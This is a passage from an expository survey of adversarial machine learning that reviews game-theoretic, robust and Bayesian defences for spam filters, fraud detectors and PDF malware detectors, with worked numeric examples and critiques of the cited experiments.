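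The penalty also weakens the argument for using a set of possible costs at all. With the penalty included, a good applicant's loss is max(G, 1 - s) and a bad applicant's is max(0, 1 + s + G). Neither loss falls as G grows, so for every classifier the worst cost is the one with the largest G, which puts every feature's cost at its lowest allowed value. The upper bounds therefore have no effect, and the learner trains for a single, deliberately cautious cost.

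The penalty can make the method prefer a classifier that rejects everyone to one that makes no mistakes. Suppose the bank uses one feature, which is 2 for good applicants and -2 for bad ones, the groups are equally large, and people can raise the feature by either 1 or 4. The score 2x - 5 puts the threshold at 2.5 and has a strategic hinge loss of zero under both costs, but its penalty is 4 under the lower cost. Giving everybody a score of -1, which rejects them all, has a loss of 1 and no penalty, so the method ranks it above the perfect classifier. The penalty does less damage when people can close only a small part of the gap between the groups. A learner can also check the finished classifier without the penalty, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest. It only needs to try the lowest and highest costs in the set, because the unpenalised loss is convex in G and so is highest at one end of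 the range.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe their focus as entirely theoretical and ran no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much accuracy loss the method would prevent on real applicants.

### Wrong estimates in experiments

Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, tested learners with wrong estimates. In their game, several organisations each train a linear regression model, and an attacker who sees all the models designs one attack to use against them all, as writers of generic malware do. The attacker's cost has the same form as in the least-squares game, with a target z and a penalty weight γ, but adds up the errors over all the learners. The learners also need to know p, the probability that the attacker alters any data point.

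The exact game is intractable, so Tong and colleagues replace it with an approximation that has a single equilibrium. For n learners with the same data, each chooses the weights w that minimise

‖Xw - y‖² + c‖w‖⁴, with c = p(n + 1)‖z - y‖² / 2γ²

A learner's assumptions about the attacker affect its model only through the number c, so errors in them can cancel. For example, a learner that assumes half the true price and a quarter of the true attack frequency still ends up with the right c, and therefore the right model.

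The experiments used five learners and three datasets: the red wines that Wang and colleagues also used, 506 Boston house prices, and 6,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, each scored for how suspicious it was. The attacker tried to raise the wine scores and house prices and to lower the scores of the malicious files. The learners kept fixed estimates of γ and p while the true values varied, and their estimates of the target were too high in some tests and too low in others. On the wines, the game-based model had lower errors than ordinary, ridge and lasso regression throughout, even when its estimates were wrong. On the house prices, it did at least as well as the others except when there was no attack. Under frequent attacks, ridge and lasso regression predicted house prices less accurately than ordinary regression, which has no penalty.

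The approximation probably explains much of this tolerance. Assuming a stronger attacker raises c, which shrinks the weights, and smaller weights limit how far any attacker can move the prediction. In the one-feature game, a single learner that assumes γ = 4 and p = 1 gets a weight of 0.91 from the approximation, compared with 2 from the exact solution. With the smaller weight, its loss is 0.25 if the true γ is 1, 0.06 if it is 4 and 0.02 if it is 16. The exact solution predicts perfectly at γ = 4 but has a loss of 0.36 at both γ = 1 and γ = 16.

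Tong and colleagues advise defenders to overestimate the attacker, because errors in the PDF test were lower when the learners had overestimated the parameters. That comparison does not support the advice. The learners' estimates were the same in every case, so the cases in which they overestimated the attacker are those in which the attacker was weaker, and a weaker attacker would cause smaller errors whatever the estimate. (It is also unclear which cases Tong and colleagues mean, since overestimating γ means underestimating the attacker.) A proper test would keep the attacker fixed and vary the estimate. In the one-feature game, a learner that overestimates the attacker, using the approximation with γ = 1 when the true value is 16, has a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.003 for the naive weight.

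The attackers in these tests were also simulated, and their cost function had the same form as the one in the learners' model, so the learners were wrong only about its parameters. A real attacker's costs might not be a squared distance.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise choosing a set just broad enough that the learner is confident it contains the true cost. The one-feature game shows how a broader set can hurt the learner. If the learner widens its range for γ from between 1 and 16 to between 0.25 and 16, the cautious weight falls from 1 to 0.5. This reduces the loss at γ = 0.25, a case that may never arise, from 0.64 to 0.56, but raises the loss at γ = 4 from 0.04 to 0.28. If the set is too narrow, it may exclude the true cost, and the guarantee does not hold outside the set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture, but do not prove, that performance would decline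 gradually there.

Bounding each cost separately also tends to make the set of possible costs too broad, because it includes the case in which every feature is at its easiest to change at once. If a fraudster who can easily disguise the size of a payment usually has trouble disguising where it was made, a set that links the two costs would be smaller and more realistic.

Choosing the bounds is the harder problem. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* separates two errors in an estimated model of people's reactions: statistical error, which comes from having too few observations, and misspecification error, which arises because no model under consideration is right and which more data will not remove. A confidence interval for γ accounts only for statistical error. Even that interval may be very wide, since Brückner and colleagues found that performance on fairly recent mail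 hardly depended on the costs assumed for senders. *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) uses unlabelled data from earlier rounds to estimate which manipulations are feasible, which could help a learner that has such data.

The learner can also model uncertainty about the altered data instead of the costs. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start from a best guess of how the data will respond to each model, then minimise the worst loss over all responses whose distribution is within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ρ from that guess. The learner doesn't have to specify which of its assumptions are wrong. If the true response is within this radius, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the real one. Xue and Sun also bound how far the learner's loss exceeds the best possible. The bound without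 this protection depends on the largest error in the guess over all possible models, while the bound with it depends on ρ and on how much the loss varies at the true optimum. They conclude that the protection does little harm when the guess is nearly right and helps when it is moderately or badly wrong, though they acknowledge that comparing two upper bounds is only suggestive.

The choice of divergence limits what this set can cover. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the true response puts data where the guess assigned zero probability. In the one-feature game, a learner that commits to w = 2 expects the feature to be exactly 0.5, but at γ = 1 it is exactly 0.2. No finite radius includes that outcome, even though the learner has only one number wrong. The method needs a guess that already contains some randomness, such as a spread of costs across the population.

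The right uncertainty set may also depend on the model the learner chooses. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's setup, a college knows this year's costs, which have the form used by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld. Next year's costs lie in an uncertainty set that depends on the weights the college uses this year.

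They compared a college that takes this into account with one that does not, using artificial data and data based on real admission statistics and costs. The first college accepted a somewhat worse result in the first year for a better one in the second, and had a lower loss overall. Part of the gain came from steering costs so that manipulation became harder. Something similar may happen with spam, where a filter that relies heavily on one feature gives people a reason to build and sell tools for disguising it. The price that a provider measured before deploying the filter would soon be higher than the real one.

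With any of these sets, a learner can at least compute how well its model would do across the range of costs, as in the first table of this section, and look for the cost beyond which a simpler model would do better. It must then judge whether the true cost could lie beyond that value. The worst-case method ignores how likely each cost is, so a learner that thinks γ is almost certainly close to 4 but cannot rule out 1 must prepare for 1. To account for likelihood, the learner needs a probability distribution over the costs.

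## Can the learner act on beliefs about the adversary instead of knowledge?

Suppose the provider in the small game does not know whether a sender who writes plainly will lose its web host. It can treat the two possibilities as two types of sender, where a type is a player's private characteristics. Under a tolerant filter, the first type keeps its host and gets 1 for writing plainly, while the second loses its host and gets -1. The provider holds a prior, a probability q that it faces the first type. If it commits to the tolerant filter, the first type writes plainly and the provider gets 3, while the second disguises its messages and the provider gets 1. The provider's average payoff is 1 + 2q, which is more than the strict filter's 2 whenever q is above one half, so it only has to judge which type is more likely.

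The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which players have private information. In his solution, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each type of each player minimises its expected cost, given the prior and the other players' strategies. Costs can be private, but the prior is common knowledge. Rios Insua and colleagues consider even this assumption unrealistic in security. A spammer who hides its costs has no obvious reason to agree with the provider about how likely each cost is.

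The objection is strongest when both players move at once, because the sender then has to predict the filter, which depends on the provider's prior. A sender who sees the filter before acting doesn't need to know that prior, so the provider can keep it private.

### A regression game with unknown costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied Harsanyi's idea to a learner that predicts a number and an adversary that moves at the same time. They found conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and compared the equilibrium strategy's predictions with those of the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

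Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the game and extend it. With squared losses, the adversary changes x to x̂ to minimise

c(w·x̂ - z)² + ‖x̂ - x‖²

where z is its target and c is the weight it puts on reaching the target. Dividing by c gives the cost function of the earlier least-squares game with γ = 1/c, so a prior over c is a prior over the price of manipulation. The learner still knows the target of every data point and the form of the cost function. The adversary's strategy is a rule that assigns a manipulation to every possible c, and the learner chooses one w for all of them.

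Großhans and colleagues' uniqueness result covers squared losses. Guo and colleagues prove a version for any convex and smooth costs, including the logistic loss, by adapting a technique from Ui's *Bayesian Nash equilibrium and variational inequalities* (2016). Their main condition, strict monotonicity, applies to any two different pairs of strategies. The change in each player's action is multiplied by the change in the slope of its own cost, and the sum of these products, averaged over the prior, must be positive. This rules out a second equilibrium. If there were two, both away from the edges of the action spaces, every slope would be zero at both, so no slope would change between them and the sum would be zero.

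The condition is hard to meet. In the one-feature game with γ = 1 and a penalty of w²/4 on the learner's weight, it holds near the equilibrium at w = 1 but fails around w = 3 when the feature is unaltered. To get the guarantee, the learner has to restrict the weights or penalise them more.

For squared adversary losses, Guo and colleagues substitute the adversary's response into the learner's cost, average over the prior and minimise over w. They present the result as the Bayesian equilibrium, but their method solves the Stackelberg game with a prior, because the learner accounts for how the adversary will react to each w, as a leader does. The two solutions can differ. In the penalised one-feature game, with γ = 1 known for certain, the equilibrium weight is 1 and the learner's total cost is 0.5, while minimising after substitution gives a weight of about 0.64 and a cost of 0.40. The Stackelberg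 problem is arguably the more useful one to solve when the adversary can see the model.

They tested it on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, using 500 for training and 500 for testing in each of ten random splits. Its errors were lower than those of ridge regression, Großhans and colleagues' algorithm, and a Nash learner that replaced the prior with its mean. The Nash learner and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior's variance was small but badly when it was large. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from allowing for uncertainty.

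The simulated adversary drew its costs from the same prior that the learner used, so the learner's beliefs were right by construction. One of the priors, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, was also odd. Unless it is truncated, it gives c a 16 per cent chance of being negative, in which case the adversary prefers to miss its own target.

### A classifier for attackers with unknown aims

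A prior can also cover what the attacker wants. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021), an attacker of type i chooses a feature vector v, such as the amount and time of a card payment. The attacker gains Uᵢ(v) if the defender misses the attack and loses Dᵢ(v) if the defender detects it. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and the defender also incurs a loss from false alarms. The defender may use any classifier and may choose among them at random. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible vectors and therefore 2 to the power of about a million classifiers.

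The problem shrinks because only the probability π(v) of flagging each vector matters to either player. If type i sends v, its expected gain is

Uᵢ(v) - π(v)[Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)]

Suppose the defender decides to let type i gain at most Gᵢ. It must then flag v with a probability of at least (Uᵢ(v) - Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)). Flagging more often only adds false alarms, so the best choice is the smallest probability that holds every type to its limit:

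π(v) = max over i of (Uᵢ(v) - Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)), or 0 if this is negative

The defender now chooses one number Gᵢ per type, however many features there are. It picks the numbers that minimise the sum of the attackers' average gain, weighted by the prior, and the expected loss from false alarms. To classify each case, it draws a new random threshold between 0 and 1 and flags v if π(v) is at least that high.

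Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 European card payments from September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. They replace the recorded frauds with a modelled fraudster who gains the amount A of an undetected payment and nothing from a detected one. The bank loses a fraction ℓ of A whenever it blocks a valid payment. The formula becomes π = 1 - G/A for payments above G, and the bank never flags smaller ones. The fraudster's expected gain is then G for every payment above G.

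Raising G by one euro gives the fraudster one euro more per attack and saves the bank ℓ euros on each valid payment above G. If p is the share of payments that are attacks, the loss and the saving balance at the best G, where the share of valid payments above G equals p/((1 - p)ℓ). This share is 29 per cent for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3 per cent for ℓ = 0.074. In Roussillon and Loiseau's results, the bank flags a payment of 700 euros about 90 per cent of the time in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second, which corresponds to values of G near 70 and 630.

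This example shows the form of the classifier, but it has only one type of fraudster, so it doesn't show how the classifier deals with uncertainty about aims. Suppose a second type makes small purchases to check that stolen cards work, and values any undetected payment at 50 euros whatever its amount. If the bank limits this type's expected gain to 45 euros and the first type's to 70, it must flag every payment with a probability of at least 10 per cent. It now flags a 20-euro payment with a probability of 10 per cent, though it would never flag one if only the first type existed. It still flags a 700-euro payment with a probability of 90 per cent.

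The basic model assumes that both players know the prior, the distribution of legitimate data and the gains of every type of attacker. The attackers' knowledge matters little to the defender, because adding the false-alarm cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's choices. The defender's strategy therefore guarantees its average payoff whatever each type does, provided that the defender's own prior is right. The defender can also use a labelled dataset in place of the prior and the distribution of legitimate data. It chooses the limits that would have worked best on the sample, and the probability that they are exactly optimal approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows.

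The learner still needs a list of adversary types, with a gain and a loss for every vector in the sample. If there are several types, the labels must also show which one carried out each attack. A bank may be able to tell a card tester from a thief afterwards, but an email provider would find it hard to tell its attackers apart.

### Forecasting the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) gives up the search for an equilibrium between the two players. It supports only the defender, who treats the attacker's decision as a random event and needs a forecast p(a|d), the probability of attack a if she makes decision d. Rios Insua and colleagues obtain the forecast for the sequential game as follows:

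1. The defender puts probability distributions on the attacker's utilities (how much he values each outcome) and on the probabilities he assigns to those outcomes.
2. She draws one set of values from these distributions and works out the attack that such an attacker would choose after seeing d.
3. She repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a is the best attack is her estimate of p(a|d).
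4. She does the same for every d and picks the decision with the highest expected utility.

In the small game, suppose the provider thinks the sender's payoff for writing plainly under the tolerant filter is equally likely to be any value from -1 to 2. In about 667 of 1,000 draws, the payoff is positive and the sender writes plainly. The tolerant filter therefore gives the provider an expected payoff of 2.33, compared with 2 for the strict one. A game theorist who gave the same prior to a provider that moves first would reach the same decision, since the sender sees the filter either way. The two approaches differ when the attacker has to guess what the defender has done.

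Unlike worst-case design, the method accounts for how likely each cost is. In the one-feature game, a learner that gives γ = 1 and γ = 16 equal probability minimises the average of its losses under the two values. The best weight is about 1.05, and the expected loss is about 0.125. The learner that assumed γ = 4 and used a weight of 2 would lose 0.36 under either value.

Much of this gain comes from avoiding a bad guess. The minimax weight of 1 has an expected loss of 0.127, while a learner that assumed γ was its average, 8.5, would use a weight of 1.16 and have an expected loss of 0.130. Beliefs make more difference when one value of γ is much more likely than the other. The next table is for a learner that thinks γ is either 1 or 4.

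| Probability that γ = 1 | Best weight | Expected loss | Expected loss with the minimax weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 1.59 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A learner with a 5 per cent doubt gives up a little accuracy in the likely case to reduce its loss in the unlikely one. Its expected loss is less than a third of the minimax learner's, but if γ turns out to be 1, it loses 0.30 instead of 0.25.

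### A spam filter that weighs possible disguises

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, built a spam filter on this idea. They started from Dalvi and colleagues' aware filter, which knows the sender's costs and can therefore work out for certain which spam messages a sender would have turned into the one received. The ARA filter gives each possible original a probability instead. If both kinds of error cost the same, it blocks a received message x′ when

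p(spam) Σₓ p(x → x′ | x, spam) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) p(x′ | legitimate)

The sum runs over every original x that the sender could have turned into x′, including x′ itself. A naive Bayes model trained on clean mail supplies all the terms except p(x → x′ | x, spam), which comes from the simulated attackers and is the probability that a spammer with message x would change it into x′.

Suppose half of all mail is spam and a message arrives containing the word "meeting". Legitimate senders write this exact message with probability 0.004 and spammers with probability 0.001, so an ordinary filter delivers it. But spammers write the same message without "meeting" with probability 0.010. If 60 per cent of the spammers who write that version would add the word, and half of those who already included it would leave the message unchanged, the probability that a spammer sends this message rises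 to 0.0065 and the filter blocks it. If only 30 per cent would add the word, the probability is 0.0035 and the filter delivers the message.

The sender in this model does not see the filter, so it has to estimate its chance of being caught. The provider is uncertain about that estimate and about the sender's gain from delivery, loss from being caught, cost per added word and appetite for risk. Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on Spambase, with 54 words, against the one-word attack from the opening example, which had left naive Bayes catching only about half the spam.

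| Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 0.886 | 0.19 | about 0.07 |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 0.761 | 0.50 | about 0.07 |
| ARA filter, attacked | 0.919 | 0.177 | 0.019 |

The two values of 0.07 are corrections. One table in the original paper gives a false-positive rate of 0.680 for naive Bayes, as do Rios Insua and colleagues, who reprint the results. Spambase contains 1,813 spam messages, or 39 per cent of the total. A filter that missed 19 per cent of these and blocked 68 per cent of legitimate mail would have an accuracy of about 0.51, not the stated 0.886. The stated accuracies imply a rate between 0.065 and 0.069, so 0.680 is probably a misprint for 0.068.

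The ARA filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did without one, mostly because it blocked less legitimate mail. The simulated sender is penalized so little for adding a word that it almost always adds one, and the filter, like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, treats a lack of disguise as a sign of legitimate mail. This inference depends on spammers behaving as predicted, so a real spammer who did not disguise a message might benefit.

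The filter also remained more accurate than naive Bayes when the sender could add two words. Its accuracy was 0.904 on Spambase, 0.824 on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and 0.958 on Ling-Spam. Naive Bayes scored 0.724, 0.534 and 0.800, and on the last two collections it missed every spam message.

### How wrong the beliefs were in the tests

In these experiments the provider knew a great deal about the sender. The provider's distribution for each of the sender's values had the true value as its mean. For the sender's gain and loss, the mean was 5 and the standard deviation was 0.1, so the provider knew both to within about 2 per cent, more precisely than most providers know a spammer's income.

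Naveiro and colleagues tested one kind of error, in which the sender's estimate of its chance of being caught differs from the value the provider expected. They compared the ARA filter with a game-theoretic filter that treated the expected value as certain. When the sender's estimate was close to that value, the two performed about equally, and an ARA filter that allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. When the estimate was far off, the ARA filter was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 0.89 when the errors followed the type of distribution built into the filter, and above 0.87 when they followed a different one.

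These tests are fair evidence that a spread of beliefs protects the provider against mistakes about how the sender sees the filter. They are weaker evidence that it protects against mistakes about costs, because the sender's true gains and cost per word always matched the central values of the provider's beliefs. No test included a sender whose cost of adding a word was, for example, ten times what the provider expected.

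### The cost of simulation

For each message, the filter has to simulate many attackers for every possible original. If a spammer could change any of the 54 words, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. The problem becomes manageable if the sender can only add a few words. A message that contains ten of the words has 11 possible originals if the sender adds at most one word, and 56 if the sender adds at most two. With 1,000 simulated attackers for each original, the two-word limit still requires 56,000 simulations to classify one email.

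Naveiro and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling the originals. When they sampled half, accuracy fell only from 0.919 to 0.905 and the typical message took half the time to process. When they sampled a tenth, accuracy was 0.841 and the filter missed 37 per cent of spam. Spreading the computation over 16 processor cores made it almost five times faster.

The method also needs a model of how likely each complete message is. Naive Bayes provides one by treating words as independent, but most modern classifiers estimate only the probability of a label given the message.

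### Distributions over attacks on neural networks

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the approach to other predictive models. It describes the adversary by a stochastic channel p(x′|x, θ), the probability that the adversary turns the input x into x′ when the model has parameters θ. The channel can be random noise, a standard attack algorithm with uncertain settings, a mixture of several such algorithms, or a neural network trained to produce attacks.

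The learner can use the channel in two ways. In the reactive defence, it trains on clean data as usual. When an input arrives, the learner works out which clean inputs could have produced it and averages the model's predictions over them. This defence generalises the spam filter and has similar practical problems. The simplest version keeps the training set in memory and needs the probability of each possible corruption, which has no closed form for many realistic attacks.

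The proactive defence moves the work to training. The learner treats each training label as if it came from a corrupted version of its input, and looks for parameters that make the labels likely on average over corruptions drawn from the channel. This requires sampling attacks from the channel, but not calculating their probabilities. Prediction afterwards is as fast as for an ordinary Bayesian model.

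Arce and colleagues claim that two well-known defences are limiting cases. The first is adversarial training. If the channel puts all its probability on the most damaging change within a distance ε, and the learner uses a single value of θ, then maximising the likelihood of the labels is the same as minimising the loss on the worst-case inputs. On this view, a learner that uses adversarial training acts as if it were certain that the attacker will choose the most damaging change.

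The second is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and predicts the class that the model chooses most often. Suppose the channel adds normally distributed noise and the learner considers all clean inputs equally likely beforehand. The clean input is then normally distributed around the received one, so averaging predictions over possible clean inputs is the same as averaging them over noisy copies of the received input. If each prediction is a single class, the class with the highest average is the one the model chooses most often.

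These connections show what each defence assumes about the attacker, but not which assumption is right. They also obscure a difference from ARA. The proactive defence averages the probability of the correct label over attacks and then takes the logarithm, whereas a learner that maximises expected utility would average the losses. The proactive defence therefore gives less weight to a rare but very damaging attack. Suppose that nine attacks in ten leave the correct label with a probability of 0.9, and the tenth reduces it to 0.01. The average probability is 0.811, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.21, whereas the average of the losses is 0.56.

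Arce and colleagues report that training a model against a distribution of attacks can also protect it from kinds of attack not included in training. If this holds widely, the distribution would not need to be accurate to be useful.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these methods need a prior, and in practice someone with experience of the attackers has to supply the numbers for it. Naveiro and colleagues use gamma distributions for the attacker's gains because a defender can specify one with a best guess and an opinion about how far off it might be. Past attacks can show how common each known type is, but Brückner and colleagues found that old mail revealed little about what changes cost a sender.

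The learner can check how much the choice of prior matters by repeating the calculation with other priors. In the one-feature game with γ equal to 1 or 16, it matters little, because the best weight lies between 1 and 1.07 whatever the probabilities are. It matters more with γ equal to 1 or 4, where the best weight ranges from 1 to 2.

Beliefs about the attacker's own beliefs are harder to specify. An attacker who cannot see the defender's decision has to forecast it. To predict his attack, the defender must estimate what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. This regress arises in simultaneous games and in the spam filter, but not in the pure sequential game, where the attacker sees the decision.

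Rios Insua and colleagues advise going up the levels until the defender has no more information to use, then assigning a non-informative distribution, meant to favour no answer over another. The spam filter stops after one step, on the assumption that the sender's estimate of the probability of being caught is centred on the provider's own probability that the message is spam.

The level at which the provider stops reasoning about the sender's beliefs can change her forecast a good deal. Suppose the two move at the same time in the small game, with its original payoffs. The sender disguises its messages if it thinks a strict filter is more likely than not. A provider with no idea what the sender expects might treat every probability it could assign to a strict filter as equally plausible. She then forecasts an even chance of disguise, which gives the strict filter an expected payoff of 3.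 If she reasons one level further and assumes the sender has noticed that the strict filter is always better for her, she forecasts certain disguise, and the payoff is 2. She picks the strict filter in both cases, but the two forecasts could lead her to different decisions about whether the filter is worth buying.

Another problem is that the forecast can accidentally give an attack a probability of zero, because it was not the best choice for any of the simulated attackers. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count of every attack. With 1,000 simulations and 55 possible attacks, an attack that never came up then has a probability of 1 in 1,055, so the filter can still recognise it.

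The correction only covers attacks that the defender has listed. The spam filter's list includes only the addition of words, so the defender gives zero probability to a spammer deleting or misspelling one. Wider distributions over gains and costs would not add these attacks to the list, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence.

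## What if the adversary can do things the learner did not list?

A worst-case guarantee, like a prior, covers only the moves the learner has listed. In the small game, the strict filter guarantees the provider a payoff of 2 whether the sender disguises its messages or writes plainly. If the sender can also write from the hijacked account of someone the recipient trusts, its messages get past either filter and the provider gets 0.

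A learner cannot cover unlisted actions by allowing for a wider range of costs. If the provider widens its range enough, it will include the true cost of adding a word, but its model will still leave out the hijacked account.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defines a threat model N as a function that assigns to each input x the set N(x) of inputs that the adversary can turn it into, including x itself. L_N(f) is the average loss of a model f when the adversary always picks the most damaging input in N(x), as adversarial training assumes.

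The learner trains with one threat model, S, while the adversary acts under another, T. The adversary is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so L_T(f) is at least as large as L_S(f). The definition does not limit how much larger it can be, so a learner that has reduced L_S to zero may still do very badly under T.

This definition covers an adversary who can do more than the learner assumed. A learner can also list moves that the adversary cannot make. Suppose the earlier sender might put its text into an image, which the strict filter would catch but the tolerant one would not. A provider that lists images as a possible move runs the strict filter and gets 2. If the sender cannot use images, the provider would have got 3 with the tolerant filter.

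### Feature vectors and working files

Both mistakes are easy to make when the learner describes the adversary's moves as changes to a list of numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors that a model receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, documents and emails. Computing an object's vector is straightforward, but an attacker who knows which vector would get past a detector still has to build a working object that has it, which is hard and, for some vectors, impossible.

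Brückner and Scheffer's spam sender moves in feature space, where it can reach any vector for a price. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a real attacker faces four kinds of constraint:

1. Available transformations are the changes that the attacker knows how to make. For example, it may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
2. Preserved semantics means that the object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
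3. Plausibility means that a person who inspects the object must take it for a genuine one.
4. Robustness to preprocessing means that the change must survive any cleaning that happens before the model sees the object, such as the removal of redundant code.

Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. A piece of code needs other code to run, and each extra piece may have features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can make a program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker generally cannot calculate their effect in advance.

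Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects exists only if there is an attack in feature space that satisfies feature constraints derived from the four above. So a model that resists every permitted change to the feature vector also resists every real attack, provided that the permitted changes include all those that real objects can produce. A simple limit on the number or size of changes often excludes some of these.

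Such a limit can make a detector block innocent files and still miss malicious ones. Suppose a detector records only whether a PDF contains JavaScript, the programming language in which many malicious PDFs carry their attack, and whether it names an author. Malicious files have JavaScript and no author. The learner assumes that an attacker can change only one feature, so it must block every file with neither JavaScript nor an author, in case an attacker has removed the script. But removing the script makes a malicious file harmless, so the learner blocks innocent anonymous documents needlessly. An attacker who hides the script from the detector and adds an author's name changes both features, and the detector cannot distinguish the file from an innocent one.

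### Hardening PDF detectors

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much these mistakes matter for real PDF detectors. They modeled the problem as a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. Two of their four detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a file's structure, meaning which objects it contains and how they are connected. The other two, PDFRate-R and PDFRate-B, are versions of the same detector and use 135 features of content and metadata, such as file size and keyword counts. PDFRate-R uses the feature values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

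They hardened the detectors by iterative retraining, which means attacking the current detector, adding the successful disguises to the training data, training again and repeating. In the feature-space version, the modelled attacker starts from a malicious file's vector x_M and looks for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ‖x - x_M‖²

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion score and λ is the price of changing features. This is the familiar two-part cost, with squared distance as the expense.

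For comparison, they retrained other copies against EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDFs. It runs each result in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that it is still malicious. They then used EvadeML to attack every detector with 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of these files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

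| Detector | Not hardened | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained in feature space | Feature space with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

The feature-space model of the attacker was good enough for hardening the content-based detectors but left large gaps in the defenses of the structure-based ones. PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without any hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues. Replacing its numeric features with binary ones had protected it completely against this attack.

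The last column shows the effect of adding domain knowledge. Tong and colleagues define conserved features as features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the file's malicious function, such as the path to an embedded script. They found eight in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in PDFRate-B, then repeated the feature-space retraining without letting the modelled attacker change them. The hardened structure-based detectors became much more robust. They also became better at classifying files that nobody had disguised. The first round of feature-space hardening had made them worse at this, especially when they had to keep false alarms below 1 per cent.

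A detector prepared for fewer moves can withstand more attacks, probably because retraining adds only the modelled attacker's best responses, not every move on the list. If that attacker is free to delete the script, deleting it may be the best response. The detector then learns from harmless files and sees too few of the disguises that work.

The choice of conserved features also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. When Tong and colleagues protected only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 resisted every attack, compared with 87 per cent when they protected the full set. Hidost resisted only 53 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the full set. Conserved features alone also make a poor detector. A version of SL2013 that used only these features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11 per cent of ordinary malware and flagged 4 per cent of harmless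 files.

### Training on one attack

Retraining on EvadeML gave the best results for SL2013 in the table, but the learner had practised against the same program that tested it. Tong and colleagues next tried attacks that the detectors had not met. One was MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose features to add to a malicious file. It got every file past most of the detectors that had trained on EvadeML, whereas the detectors hardened with conserved features caught every file. (Tong and colleagues applied MalGAN to feature vectors and did not build the PDFs, on the grounds that adding objects to a file is easy.)

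EvadeML can add objects as well as delete them, so its list of moves is at least as long as MalGAN's. But unlike MalGAN, EvadeML is a search procedure, so a learner that trains on its output prepares only for the disguises the search finds, which may be a small part of what the same moves allow.

Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that hid the conserved features by exploiting a flaw in how their implementation of PDFRate read files. A PDFRate-B detector that relied only on those features caught nothing. The version retrained in feature space with conserved features still caught 98 per cent, because it had learned to use many other features. PDFRate-R caught all the files after ordinary feature-space retraining but only about 30 per cent after training on EvadeML. In these tests, detectors trained on a rough model of many changes were better at catching an unexpected attack than those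 trained on an accurate model of one attack.

Hardening helped the structure-based detectors less when an attack used parts of a PDF that they do not record. SL2013 and Hidost look only for common structural paths, and the Reverse Mimicry attack inserted scripts elsewhere. Tong and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be inherently hard to harden. A learner cannot fix this by changing the weights, because the information is missing from the model's input.

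### Counting changes to Android apps

The number of features an attacker must change is a common measure of a detector's strength. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this measure on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. They compared DREBIN with Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features to escape detection.

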